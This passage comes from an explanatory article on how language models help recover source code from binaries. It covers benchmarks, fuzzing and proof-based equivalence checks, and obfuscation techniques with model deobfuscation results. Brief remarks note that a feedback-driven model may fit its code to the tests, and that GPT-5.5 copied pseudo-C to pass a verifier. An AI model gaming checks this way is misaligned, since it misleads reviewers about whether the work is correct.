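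The comparison with other models also favors AutoDecompiler. From assembly, the 6.7-billion-parameter version averaged 72.9% over both sets and GPT-5.6 averaged 57.9%, but GPT-5.6 received no feedback. The paper doesn't describe separate tests for the feedback and the final score, so a model that is given its failures may partly be fitting its code to the tests. The training didn't transfer well. The model was trained on GCC binaries and pseudo-C from IDA, and its HumanEval score fell from 94.1% to 65.3% on binaries compiled with Clang and to 50.6% on pseudo-C from Ghidra.

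### Generating many candidates and choosing one

*Decaf* generates 32 candidates for each function instead of revising its first attempt. It discards those that don't compile and compares the machine code of the rest with the original. If a candidate compiles to the same bytes, apart from addresses that get filled in later, *Decaf* picks it. If none does, a second language model, trained on pairs of functions known to behave alike or differently, scores how likely each candidate is to behave like the original.

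| How *Decaf* chose among its candidates | Functions that passed their tests |
|---|---|
| One candidate only | 59.1% |
| The candidate its own model found most probable | 64.2% |
| The candidate closest to the original bytes | 81.1% |
| Identical bytes if available, otherwise the scoring model | 83.9% |
| A perfect choice every time | 88.3% |

These figures are for stripped, optimised functions. Most of the improvement came from recompiling and comparing bytes, and the scoring model added less than three points. The model's own confidence was a poor predictor of whether its output was correct.

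For 70.9% of the functions, the chosen candidate compiled to the same bytes as the original. This is the best result a reviewer could hope for, because identical machine code behaves identically no matter who or what wrote the source. A match requires the original compiler and settings. When *Decaf* recompiled its candidates with Clang instead of GCC, none matched and the pass rate dropped to 70.5%.

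Another approach is to have a model review the code. DeGPT splits the work into three roles. One decides whether the pseudo-C needs simpler structure, comments or better names, another proposes the edits, and a third accepts or rejects them, helped by a check on whether they change the code's meaning. Kohli and colleagues tried a simpler version in which a model reviewed Gemma's output without compiling it. Readability improved by 14%, but the pass rate rose only from 47% to 51%. The reviewer just reread the same text, so it had no new evidence to work from.

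### Eight systems compared

Papers on these systems are hard to compare because they use different binaries and different measures. Kohli and colleagues counted 53 measures in 22 papers. They therefore ran eight systems on the same 500 ExeBench functions, which they compiled for nine processor architectures at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols, for a total of 45,000 binaries. Systems that rely on a general-purpose model all used the same Gemma model.

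They scored the output in seven ways:

- *Callable*: the share of functions that compile and that the test program can call, which requires the right parameters.
- *Tests*: the share that produce the right outputs on test inputs.
- *Bytes*: the share that recompile to the original machine code.
- *Readability*: the change in a readability index compared with the plain pseudo-C. A negative score means the output was harder to read.
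- *Data flow*: how far values pass between variables as they did in the original.
- *Syntax*: how much of the original's grammatical structure reappears.
- *Text*: how closely the characters match the original source.

| System | Callable | Tests | Bytes | Readability | Data flow | Syntax | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 22% | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
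| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 19% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| LLM4Decompile (pseudo-C) | 42% | 26% | 14% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DeGPT | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| SCCDEC | 18% | 7% | 6% | −0.33 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| LLM4Decompile (assembly) | 14% | 5% | 4% | −0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Nova | 9% | 3% | 3% | −0.29 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The best system depends on whether the reviewer needs to run the code or read it. Agent4Decompile, which repairs its output in response to compiler errors and test runs, was well ahead on tests, but its output was barely more readable than the pseudo-C it started from. FidelityGPT, which finds and corrects typical decompiler distortions, produced the most readable code, and SK2Decompile came closest to the original text.

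Comparing the first two columns of scores shows how often a function looks finished but is wrong. About 9% of Agent4Decompile's callable functions failed their tests, compared with about 26% for FidelityGPT and about 38% for SK2Decompile.

The last three systems in the table start from assembly, and their averages understate how well they do on the architecture they were trained on. They were trained on assembly for 64-bit x86 processors, and on those binaries they passed 22% to 26% of the time, against 31% to 64% for the systems that use pseudo-C. On every other architecture they passed 7% or less. Ghidra's output looks much the same whatever the processor, so the systems that refine it avoid this problem.

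Pass rates still vary by architecture. Two of the embedded architectures, ARMv7-M and ARMv8-M, use Thumb-2, a compact instruction set common in the small chips inside connected devices. Agent4Decompile passed 40% and 41% of the time on these, compared with 61% to 68% on the other seven. SK2Decompile's pass rate fell to 29% and 28%, and was lower still on 64-bit RISC-V, at 19%.

Optimisation lowered the scores too. Agent4Decompile fell from 64% with no optimisation to 54% at the most aggressive level, FidelityGPT from 42% to 32%, and SK2Decompile from 42% to 30%. Scores on code optimised for size were close to those at the middle levels. Removing the symbols hardly affected the best systems. Agent4Decompile scored 59% with symbols and 58% without.

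Languages other than C were much harder to decompile. Kohli and colleagues had a language model translate 50 of the C functions into five other languages and checked the translations against the original tests. They then compiled the translations and asked Gemma to recover either the original language or equivalent C, with one round of feedback from compiler errors.

| Language of the original | Passed when recovered in that language | Passed when recovered as C |
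|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | 59% |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| Go | 16% | 7% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

The C++ and Rust figures may understate how well the model recovered the logic. In 80% to 88% of those cases, the output compiled but had the wrong parameters, so the test program couldn't call it. The Fortran results were more worrying, because 82% of the outputs ran but gave wrong answers. Go and Rust binaries also contain a lot of code that the language itself adds, such as memory management, which the model couldn't turn into plain C.

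All these scores come from short, isolated functions. ExeBench was also public before the models were trained, so their training data may include the answers. Scores on a private program could well be lower.

### Analysts working with a model

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied whether any of this helps human analysts, which test scores don't show. For *Decompiling the Synergy*, they surveyed 153 practitioners, then recorded more than 109 hours of 24 novices and 24 experts working on two binaries. The binaries were in the style of Capture the Flag, a security contest in which players analyse unfamiliar programs, and were meant to resemble real software. Participants used a plugin for IDA whose default model was GPT-4o, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), a survey of the field.

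According to a summary of Basque's conference presentation, using the model roughly doubled the rate at which novices understood the software, bringing them up to the experts' level. Most of the benefit came from asking the model to summarise functions. The experts gained almost nothing, possibly because the model supplied knowledge they already had, such as what a familiar algorithm looks like in pseudo-C. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though, so a stronger model might help them more.

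The study found harms as well as benefits. A wrong summary is likely to do more damage when a novice uses it, because a novice lacks the experience to spot the error. The expert in Votipka and colleagues' study who distrusted infinite loops had learned what mistakes his decompiler tends to make. A language model's mistakes are harder to learn in this way. For example, the factoring function was missing a condition, but its loop still looked ordinary.

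### When to trust the readable version

A model's names and summaries are worth the risk while the reviewer is still deciding where to look. Someone with 3,000 unnamed functions can tolerate a few bad labels if each one wastes only a few minutes. The risk is greater when a label is a reason to skip a function, because nobody will go back and find the mistake.

A language model can produce correct code with misleading names. *Decaf*'s best candidate for the factoring function returned the right numbers, but the model had named it `get_shape` and given it a record called `image_t` with fields for columns and rows. The original function, `createDimensions`, filled a plain array and had nothing to do with images. A reviewer who saw `image_t` in the recovered source might waste time looking for other image code.

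The model's version isn't enough to settle a conclusion that depends on an exact condition, such as whether a program checks a length before copying data. Automated scanners also miss flaws in reconstructed code. *Decaf* tested 148 functions with known security flaws, all of which a scanner called CodeQL had detected in the original source. CodeQL found only 17.6% of them in *Decaf*'s reconstructions and 0.8% in Ghidra's output, so a clean scan of recovered code isn't evidence that the program is safe.

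Conventional decompilers are also more accurate than these comparisons suggest. When *Decaf* ran Ghidra's plain output for the same stripped, optimised functions as before, only 34.2% of the functions passed all their tests, mainly because declarations were missing. The logic was mostly right, though the code was unpleasant to read. Once a custom exporter wrote out the types, functions and global variables that the code referred to, 80.3% of the functions passed, compared with 59.1% for a single attempt by *Decaf*'s model and 83.9% for the full system.

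One compromise is to accept only names and comments from the model and leave the decompiler's logic unchanged. A reviewer who wants the full rewrite should compare its conditions, loop limits and calls with those in the decompiler's pseudo-C. Ghidra's version of the factoring function has names like `iVar2` and a `goto` out of the middle of a loop, but it includes the multiplication that LLM4Decompile left out.

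## Checking a reconstruction against the original

A reviewer can compare a short function with its pseudo-C by eye, but this is slow and a missing condition is easy to overlook. The table lists five checks that are more systematic, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The reconstruction compiles | It is valid C | A compiler and any missing declarations |
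| It passes existing tests | It agrees with the reference on those inputs | Tests, which a lone binary rarely comes with |
| It agrees under fuzzing | It agrees on many inputs, chosen to reach most of the reference's code | A way to run both programs, and minutes per function |
| A solver proves it equivalent | It agrees on every input that the proof covers | Usually seconds, but often there is no answer |
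| It recompiles to the same bytes | It is the same machine code, so it behaves identically | The right compiler and options, and often many attempts |

The order isn't strict. A fuzzer may run a loop a thousand times, for example, while some proofs cover only the first few passes.

### Ten tests and a grid

Compiling is a minimal check, but code must pass it before anyone can run it. Tests are more informative, but Bi, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Echo* that real binaries rarely come with them and that running malware to test it is risky. Published tests can also be wrong. *Decaf* re-ran ExeBench's original functions and often got results that differed from the stored outputs, so it recorded new ones.

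*Differential testing* means running the reference and the reconstruction on the same inputs and comparing what they do. The reviewer doesn't need stored answers, because the reference supplies the expected result for any input. The hard part is choosing inputs that expose a difference.

Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, give an example from ExeBench. The function `decode6` takes an item's number and works out its position in a grid. It fills the grid in bands six columns wide, and the last band takes whatever columns remain. Here is the core of the original, slightly simplified:

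```c
D = 6;
col = v / (height * 6);
maxcol = (width - 4) / 6;
if (col >= maxcol) { col = maxcol; D = width - maxcol * 6; }
w = v - col * height * 6;
*x = col * 6 + w % D;
*y = height - 1 - w / D;
```

And here is SK2Decompile's reconstruction, with the same names where possible:

```c
r = 6;
col = v / (height * r);
maxcol = (width - 4) / r;
if (col >= maxcol) { col = maxcol; r = width - maxcol * r; }
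w = v - col * height * r;
*x = col * r + w % r;
*y = height - 1 - w / r;
```

The original uses the constant 6 for the spacing between bands and the variable `D` for the width of the current band, which may change. SK2Decompile uses `r` for both. An example is item 100 in a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high. In C, `/` between whole numbers drops the remainder and `%` gives it.

| Step | Original | SK2Decompile |
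|---|---|---|
| Band | 100 / (8 × 6) = 2 | 100 / (8 × 6) = 2 |
| Last band | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 |
| Width of the last band | D = 16 − 2 × 6 = 4 | r = 16 − 2 × 6 = 4 |
| Place within the band | 100 − 2 × 8 × 6 = 4 | 100 − 2 × 8 × 4 = 36 |
| x | 2 × 6 + 4 % 4 = 12 | 2 × 4 + 36 % 4 = 8 |
| y | 8 − 1 − 4 / 4 = 6 | 8 − 1 − 36 / 4 = −2 |

The original gives (12, 6), but the reconstruction gives (8, −2), which is off the grid, so a caller that used it as an array index could access the wrong memory. The reconstruction goes wrong only when the item is in the last band and that band isn't six columns wide. In all ten of ExeBench's tests for this function, the item falls in an earlier band, so SK2Decompile passed them all.

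LLM4Decompile also passed all ten but made a different mistake. It replaced the comparison `col >= maxcol` with `v >= maxcol * height * 6`. The two are equivalent for ordinary grids. But if the grid is 10 billion columns wide and a billion rows high, the product is about 10<sup>19</sup>, which is too large for a signed 64-bit number. It wraps around to a negative number, and the function puts item 0 in the last band. Nobody has a grid that size, so a reviewer might reasonably ignore this mistake unless an attacker can choose the width.

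### Growing the inputs from the reference

Liu and colleagues found both mistakes with a system called Decompile-Diverge. For each function, it generates a *driver*, a small program that turns the bytes of a file into arguments and calls the function. It then runs AFL++, a *coverage-guided fuzzer*, on the reference. The fuzzer changes inputs at random and keeps any that make the program run code it hadn't reached before, building up a set that covers most of the function. The system finishes this set before it uses any decompiler's output.

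The system then inserts the reconstructed function and runs it on the same inputs. One build detects crashes with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Another records the return value, the bytes the function wrote and the program's global variables. A reconstruction *matches* if it agrees with the reference on every input and *diverges* if it differs on at least one. The comparison masks memory addresses because they can change from run to run for harmless reasons.

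For `decode6`, the fuzzer produced 100 inputs. SK2Decompile's version matched the original on 70 of them and LLM4Decompile's on 66. The plain output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched on all 100.

The full experiment covered 3,089 functions and tested Ghidra and Hex-Rays on their own, plus eight language-model systems, one of them in two configurations. Three of the collections came with tests, and 12,133 reconstructions passed every test they had. Of these, 4.9% still diverged from the original on the fuzzer's inputs, and the highest rate was 13%, for Nova on HumanEval. In 77% of the divergent cases, the reconstruction produced different output without crashing. A reviewer who has tests should run them as well as the fuzzer, because 1.2% of all the reconstructions checked both ways failed a supplied test but matched the original on every generated input.

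The error rate was considerably higher on real code than the rate of about one in twenty on short benchmark functions. Liu and colleagues used 291 functions from libraries on GitHub and 287 functions with publicly disclosed security flaws. LLM4Decompile and DeGPT (here running on a newer model than its original one) rewrite Ghidra's output, while GLM-5.2 and SK2Decompile rewrite Hex-Rays' output.

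| System | GitHub: compiles | GitHub: matches | Flawed: compiles | Flawed: matches | Flawed: loses the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| LLM4Decompile | 90% | 62% | 64% | 38% | 9% |
| DeGPT | 74% | 69% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 23% | 19% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 80% | 71% | 31% | 25% | 3% |
| SK2Decompile | 41% | 32% | 11% | 7% | 2% |

On the GitHub functions, LLM4Decompile raised the share that compiled from Ghidra's 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that matched the original's behavior from 74% to 62%. Ranking the two by how often their code compiles would therefore put the less accurate one first. When Ghidra's code compiled, it was nearly always right, whereas almost a third of LLM4Decompile's compiled functions behaved differently from the original. LLM4Decompile matched 42 functions that Ghidra didn't, but failed to match 77 that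 Ghidra had right.

The last column is the most worrying for a security reviewer. Each flawed function came with an input that makes the original crash. LLM4Decompile produced compilable code for 183 of the 287 functions, and in 25 of those the crash was gone. Someone fuzzing or reading the recovered source to find that flaw could conclude that the program was safe. Still, LLM4Decompile matched more of the flawed functions than Ghidra did, because so much of Ghidra's output for them didn't compile.

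### Invented fields, types and calls

Most of these errors came from the rewriting. Of the 82 GitHub functions on which LLM4Decompile diverged, Ghidra's version had diverged on only five. (For some of the other 77, Ghidra's version didn't compile, so nobody can say whether its logic was right.)

Liu and colleagues trace the errors to names that the models introduce. An expression such as `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` is hard to read, but it specifies which bytes the program accesses. To turn it into `image->width`, a model has to supply a record and a field that the binary doesn't contain. The field's name can't cause an error by itself, but its declaration can, because it determines where the field starts and how many bytes it has. If the model omits an earlier field, the program will read the wrong part of the record. Models also replaced a project's own functions and macros with similar ones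 from the standard library, which may behave slightly differently.

A field, type or called function counted as introduced if its name appeared in neither the pseudo-C nor the original source. On GitHub, 53% of the compiled functions with such a name diverged, compared with 20% of those without. On the flawed functions, the figures were 59% and 31%. Inventions and errors are probably both more common in complicated functions, so this doesn't prove that one causes the other, but the gap remained among functions of similar length. DeGPT also fits the pattern. It removed only 16% of the decompiler's placeholders, invented very little and stayed close to Ghidra's results.

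The match rates are upper bounds, because a function that matched might still differ on an input the fuzzer never tried or in something the system didn't record. A reproducible divergence, however, is a real difference. The inputs reached an average of 82% of the branches in the GitHub functions and 74% in the flawed functions. They also came from exploring the original, so nothing steers the fuzzer towards a branch that exists only in the reconstruction.

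Fuzzing also takes time. The GitHub and flawed functions got ten minutes each, and at that rate a program with 3,000 functions would occupy one processor core for three weeks. Longer runs didn't increase coverage.

### Why no checker can settle every case

It would be better to have a tool that takes any two programs and always says correctly whether they behave the same. No such tool can exist. Suppose someone had one, and gave it the addition function together with this version:

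```c
unsigned add2(unsigned x, unsigned y) { mystery(); return x + y; }
```

Let `mystery` be any piece of code that has no effect on the rest of the program. If `mystery` eventually finishes, the two functions are equivalent. If it runs forever, `add2` never returns, so they aren't equivalent. The tool could therefore determine whether any piece of code finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

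*Rice's theorem*, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as behaving like a given binary. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as containing a loop, which a tool can check by scanning the code.

The theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a tool could in principle check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for *every* pair of programs. Many pairs are easy to compare, and a tool can avoid wrong answers if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided. SymDec, the system in *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026), compares a recompiled program with the original binary and reports no difference, a confirmed difference,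 or an inconclusive result.

### Proofs within limits

The usual technique is *symbolic execution*, in which a tool runs a program with symbols in place of numbers and builds formulas for the results. It then gives the formulas to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy them.

In the factoring function, LLM4Decompile's loop left out the condition `x * y == size` and stopped on `x >= y` alone. The solver can search for values that make one loop stop but not the other, such as x = 3, y = 3 and size = 10. If no such values existed, the solver could prove that the two conditions agree on every input.

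Loops are harder because the number of times they will run isn't known in advance. One option is to set a limit and treat the loop as, say, eight copies of its body. For the stock-counting function, this would cover every list of up to eight items with every possible combination of quantities. Eight items alone have 2<sup>256</sup> combinations, which is far too many to test. The proof doesn't cover longer lists, but a mistake in how the function adds up quantities would usually show up with far fewer items. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) makes much the same point about Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations this way. Alive2 can approve a faulty optimisation, but it still catches many.

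A reviewer also needs to know which results the proof compares. According to Abusabha and Hwang, D-Helix, the tool that flagged 4,515 faulty functions, compares return values. (According to *DeCompCert* (2026), the 93,000 functions it examined came from both Ghidra and another decompiler, angr.) Comparing only return values would miss both errors in `decode6`, which returns nothing and writes its results to memory.

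### How Faultless compares two functions

Faultless, a tool for checking the output of language-model decompilers, executes two C functions symbolically and tries to prove that they return the same values, leave the same values in memory and make the same calls. When a function branches, Faultless follows both sides and merges the results into one formula, so the number of separate paths doesn't grow exponentially.

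The tool handles loops by induction. Suppose two versions of a loop both keep a running total and a position in a list. The tool first shows that the two totals are equal and the two positions are equal when the loops start. It then assumes that they are equal at the start of some pass and shows that they are still equal at the end, and that both loops continue under the same condition. Together these steps cover any number of passes. The method requires each loop in one function to correspond to a loop in the other, so it can fail when a compiler has restructured the loops.

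A reviewer without the source uses Faultless to compare the model's version with a conventional decompiler's pseudo-C. A proof therefore shows agreement with the pseudo-C, including any mistakes in it. Faultless makes several other assumptions:

- Both functions come with type definitions, but the functions they call may be missing. The tool assumes that matching calls with the same arguments have the same result.
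- The order of calls doesn't matter. A function that prints "a" and then "b" counts as equivalent to one that prints them the other way round.
- Where possible, whole numbers have no maximum size. This avoids false alarms when a decompiler gets the width of a variable wrong, but it also hides overflow errors like LLM4Decompile's in `decode6`.

Dramko and colleagues tested the tool on pairs that should be equivalent, each consisting of an original function and Hex-Rays's version of it. The tool proved 51.4% of them equivalent for unoptimised code and between 43% and 45% for optimised code. It crashed on another 17% to 21%. They examined 30 of the pairs it had failed to prove equivalent and found that four contained real decompiler errors, so the tool had correctly rejected them. Bugs or problems with the data, rather than limits of the method, caused most of the other failures.

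The researchers also compared Faultless's verdicts with unit tests on 881 ExeBench functions that a language model had reconstructed. Excluding crashes, the two methods agreed 87.2% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were over functions that passed their tests but that Faultless couldn't prove correct.

More seriously, it "proved" six functions that failed their tests. In one case the test was wrong, which leaves five false proofs. These are less than 1% of all its proofs, but about one in 15 of the faulty functions on which it gave a verdict. Four of the five came from a known gap in how it tracks memory that a loop writes to, which means it can't distinguish a function that sets every value in a linked list to 0 from one that sets them all to 1.

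At these rates, a proof of equivalence from Faultless is good evidence but shouldn't be the only evidence, and a failure to prove equivalence means little. Faultless took less than a second for 90.1% of the pairs, so a reviewer can run it on every function and fuzz only those it can't prove equivalent.

Faultless can also send the problems it finds back to the model. In one case GPT-5.5 had replaced a function call with a simple array lookup, which dropped the extra checks the function performed. Faultless reported the missing call, and the model restored it. With up to three rounds of such feedback, the share of GPT-5.5's functions that Faultless could prove equivalent to unoptimised pseudo-C rose from 73.5% to 92.1%. Some of that gain is of little use, because the model often responded by copying the pseudo-C more closely, for instance by changing `root->left` back to `*(long *)(a1 + 8)`.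 This makes equivalence easier to prove but defeats the purpose of using a model.

*DeCompCert* comes closest to a full guarantee. It decompiles 64-bit ARM binaries and returns a reconstruction only if a mathematically proven validator accepts it. However, it works only on binaries from CompCert, a C compiler that is also proven correct. Most binaries a reviewer sees will have come from other compilers.

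### Recompiling to the same bytes

If the reconstruction compiles to the same machine code as the original, analysts can confirm that the two are equivalent without running either program or reasoning about loops. This makes the check attractive for malware. But getting the same machine code is difficult because it depends on the compiler's version and options as well as on the source.

Echo searches for the source code and the compiler configuration together. A language model proposes both, then Echo compiles the code and measures how far the result is from the target. It can try 29 compiler versions with 29 sets of options. If nothing matches, it uses the remaining differences to revise the source. A match must have the same instructions, constants and call targets as the target program, but its code and data can be at different addresses.

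Bi and colleagues tested Echo on Mirai, malware that infects internet-connected devices and whose source is public. Echo matched 22 of 62 functions (35.5%), while GPT-5.6 matched 12.9% even with 20 attempts at each. The options used to build the malware weren't among those Echo could try, but other combinations sometimes produced the same code.

A reconstruction can be correct even if it doesn't match the original exactly. In some of the Mirai functions, the only difference was that the compiler used register `r14d` where the original used `r13d`, or reserved eight more bytes of memory for the function's variables. But a small difference can also be a sign of a real error. In one benchmark function, the only mismatches were in the large constants that compilers multiply by instead of dividing. The constants differed because the model's code tested for multiples of 3 and 5, while the original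 tested for multiples of 11 and 13.

A match shows that the reconstructed source is correct only for that compiler and those options, because a different compiler may treat ambiguous C differently. It also doesn't show that the names are right or that the source is the original, since even the version that adds one unit at a time would match.

An exact reconstruction reproduces every mistake in the original. For example, an exact copy of one of the 287 flawed functions has to crash on the same malicious input. The 25 functions that stopped crashing count as failures, though some may be safer than the originals. Comparison with the original can't show that the crash was a mistake, because the original's behavior is the standard for correctness. If the height of the grid is zero, `decode6` divides by zero, and so will any exact reconstruction. We can't tell from the matching bytes whether the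 programmer overlooked that case or made sure that no caller would pass a zero.

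## Reading code that was made hard to read

The binaries discussed so far were hard to read because compilers discard whatever a processor doesn't need. Other programs are deliberately *obfuscated*, meaning rewritten to be harder to understand without changing how they behave. Companies obfuscate code to protect trade secrets and licence checks, and malware authors do it to slow analysts down and evade scanners. Tools called obfuscators do the rewriting automatically. Researchers often test OLLVM, a modified compiler, and Tigress, which rewrites C source code.

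### Fake branches and shuffled blocks

The crudest trick is *junk code*, instructions whose results the program never uses. Data-flow analysis removes it, just as it removed the unused carry flag from the stock-counting function. Obfuscators therefore try to make the junk look useful, often by putting it behind an *opaque predicate*, a condition that always has the same outcome but looks as though it might not. Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025), in *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, print one that OLLVM inserted. Simplified, it reads:

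```c
if (((x * (x - 1)) & 1) == 0 || y < 10) real_code();
else junk();
```

The operation `& 1` gives a number's lowest bit, which is 0 for even numbers. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so x(x − 1) is always even and the junk code never runs. An analyst can often spot this trick because the same unusual test on the same two variables appears in block after block.

The systematic approach is symbolic execution, in which the analyst asks a solver for values of `x` and `y` that make the condition false and deletes the branch if none exist. Watching the program run gives weaker evidence, since genuine code may also not run during the analysis. School algebra can also mislead. In 32-bit signed arithmetic, x² ≥ 0 fails when x is 46,341, because the square is too large and wraps around to −2,147,479,015. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation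 Tasks* (Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless gives x² ≥ 0 as another condition that always holds.

*Control-flow flattening* hides the order in which blocks run. Here is the stock-counting loop after flattening:

```c
int state = 3, total = 0, i = 0;
while (1) {
    switch (state) {
    case 3: state = (i < count) ? 7 : 5; break;
    case 5: return total;
    case 7: total += items[i++].quantity; state = 3; break;
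    }
}
```

In the control-flow graph, nearly every block now leads back to the `switch`, called the *dispatcher*, and analysts recognise the technique by this pattern. To undo it, the analyst writes down which states can follow each state. State 3 leads to 7 or 5, state 7 leads back to 3, and state 5 ends the function. States 3 and 7 therefore form a loop with one exit, so the analyst can remove the dispatcher.

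This gets much harder if the program calculates the next state with a long formula instead of storing a plain 7. The analyst can then record an *execution trace*, a list of the instructions that ran, and read the states from that. But a trace contains only the transitions that happened, so if every list in the test runs was empty, state 7 would never appear.

### Addition in disguise

Long formulas are a technique of their own. A *mixed Boolean-arithmetic expression* combines ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits, such as XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ, and AND, which gives 1 where both are 1. For example, an obfuscator can replace x + y with

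(x XOR y) + 2(x AND y)

With 5 and 3, this works out as follows:

```
5         = 101
3         = 011
5 XOR 3   = 110 = 6
5 AND 3   = 001 = 1
6 + 2 × 1 = 8
```

The trick is ordinary column addition. In each column, XOR gives the digit to write down and AND gives the carry, which counts double because it moves one column to the left. For single bits a and b, a + b = (a XOR b) + 2(a AND b), as the cases 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1 confirm. Column i of a binary number is worth 2<sup>i</sup>, so adding up all the columns gives

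x + y = Σ 2<sup>i</sup>(x<sub>i</sub> + y<sub>i</sub>) = Σ 2<sup>i</sup>(x<sub>i</sub> XOR y<sub>i</sub>) + 2 Σ 2<sup>i</sup>(x<sub>i</sub> AND y<sub>i</sub>)

and the right-hand side is (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y). The two sides are equal as whole numbers, so they stay equal when a 32-bit register keeps only the remainder after division by 2<sup>32</sup>.

*GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic* (2026) measures an expression's size by counting its variables and operators. By that count, x + y has size 3, and the disguised version has size 11 if the doubling is written as an addition. The disguised version also contains plus signs, so the obfuscator can apply the rule repeatedly.

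Such an expression is hard to simplify by algebra because the familiar rules for addition don't apply to XOR. GooMBA, a tool inside the Hex-Rays decompiler, combines rewriting rules with a solver that confirms the result is equivalent to the original, according to *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), a benchmark of deobfuscation methods. It can get stuck on expressions that its rules don't cover.

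*Program synthesis* runs the disguised code on sample inputs, records the outputs, and searches for a short expression that fits them, for instance by trying x, y, x AND y, x + y and so on in order of size. Because it ignores the form of the disguised expression, the length of the disguise doesn't matter if the calculation behind it is short. If the original calculation was itself complicated, as in a good encryption routine, there may be no short expression to find. QSynthesis also requires the analyst to mark the obfuscated region by hand, and Xyntia accepts only snippets.

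The samples can also mislead. Suppose they are (1, 2), (4, 3) and (8, 5), with outputs 3, 7 and 13. Addition fits, but so does x OR y, which gives 1 wherever at least one bit is 1. The pair (5, 3) tells them apart, because the sum is 8 and the OR is 7. Adding more samples makes such accidents less likely without ruling them out. Consider this expression, in which the comparison counts as 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise:

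```c
x + y + (x == 3735928559)
```

A million random pairs have about a one in 4,300 chance of including that value of `x`, so the synthesis tool will almost certainly report `x + y`. An analyst who accepts the report has missed a trigger that somebody may have planted. (Hidden behaviour in neural networks raises the same difficulty.) The analyst can use a solver to look for an input on which the original code and `x + y` differ.

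Testing a few inputs can prove that two expressions are equal, but only if the analyst already knows what kind of expressions they are. If both are sums of bitwise terms in x and y with constant multipliers, every bit position follows the same rule, so expressions that agree on (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) agree on all inputs. This does not hold once variables can be multiplied together. For example, x × y and x AND y agree on those four pairs, but 2 × 3 is 6 and 2 AND 3 is 2.

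### Encrypted code and private instruction sets

Some programs store most of their code in encrypted form and decrypt it when they start. The signs are a small readable part, a large block of random-looking bytes and very few strings. The encryption is often trivial, such as XOR with a key. With a key of 90, the letter H (72) becomes 18, and a second XOR with 90 restores 72.

The analyst usually lets the program decrypt its own code, waits until it jumps into memory it has just written, and copies that memory to a file. This fails if the program decrypts one function at a time and erases each one afterwards, or if the decryption key comes from a server that no longer responds.

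In *virtualisation*, the obfuscator invents an instruction set, translates the program into it, and ships the result with an interpreter. A disassembler shows only the interpreter, because the translated program looks like data. *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation* (2026) looks for the typical parts of the interpreter: a dispatcher that selects the next instruction and *handlers* that each carry out one kind of instruction. Handlers tend to be short, which suits synthesis. Once the analyst knows what every handler does, they can write a disassembler for the invented instruction set, but the next protected program may use a different one.

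Most attempts to undo virtualisation therefore rely on running the code, according to the same paper. The trace of executed instructions is enormous, because the interpreter needs many instructions to carry out one of the original's. *Taint tracking* reduces it by marking the program's input, then every value calculated from a marked value. The analyst can set aside the instructions that don't use marked values, which include much of the interpreter's housekeeping, and use symbolic execution on the rest to get a formula for the output.

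Taint tracking has trouble with branches. In

```c
if (x == 1) y = 1; else y = 0;
```

`y` depends entirely on `x`, but the program only copies a constant into `y`. A tool that follows only calculations will miss this dependence, while one that also marks everything controlled by a branch that depends on a marked value may mark most of the program.

Combining obfuscation techniques multiplies the time analysis takes. Mohseni and colleagues cite an experiment by Banescu and colleagues in which a solver needed about 7.5 seconds for a problem from the original program and about 438 seconds after virtualisation and flattening.

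### What language models get right and wrong

Language models are better at recovering a program's structure than its exact arithmetic. Tkachenko and colleagues at Promon, which sells software protection, obfuscated one short C function with OLLVM. The function picks one of four formulas based on the remainder when its input is divided by 4. They gave the assembly to eight commercial models available in March 2025 and rated how much human help each one needed.

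GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and o1 undid control-flow flattening without help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly did, and it was the only model to remove the fake branches without help. Replacing simple operations with longer equivalents was much more effective against the models. No model tested on all three techniques combined recovered the function, even with expert hints.

Some models mistook an always-true condition for a real loop. DeepSeek R1 reported that the function applied its formula exactly ten times. On the combined version, it inserted constants such as `0xDEADBEEF`, a programmers' joke that appears nowhere in the binary. Claude's answer to the disguised arithmetic dropped the function's main constant and produced a pattern that Tkachenko and colleagues call elegant but do not verify. A single test refutes it, since for an input of 0 the original returns 1,968,546,174 and Claude's version returns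 −6.

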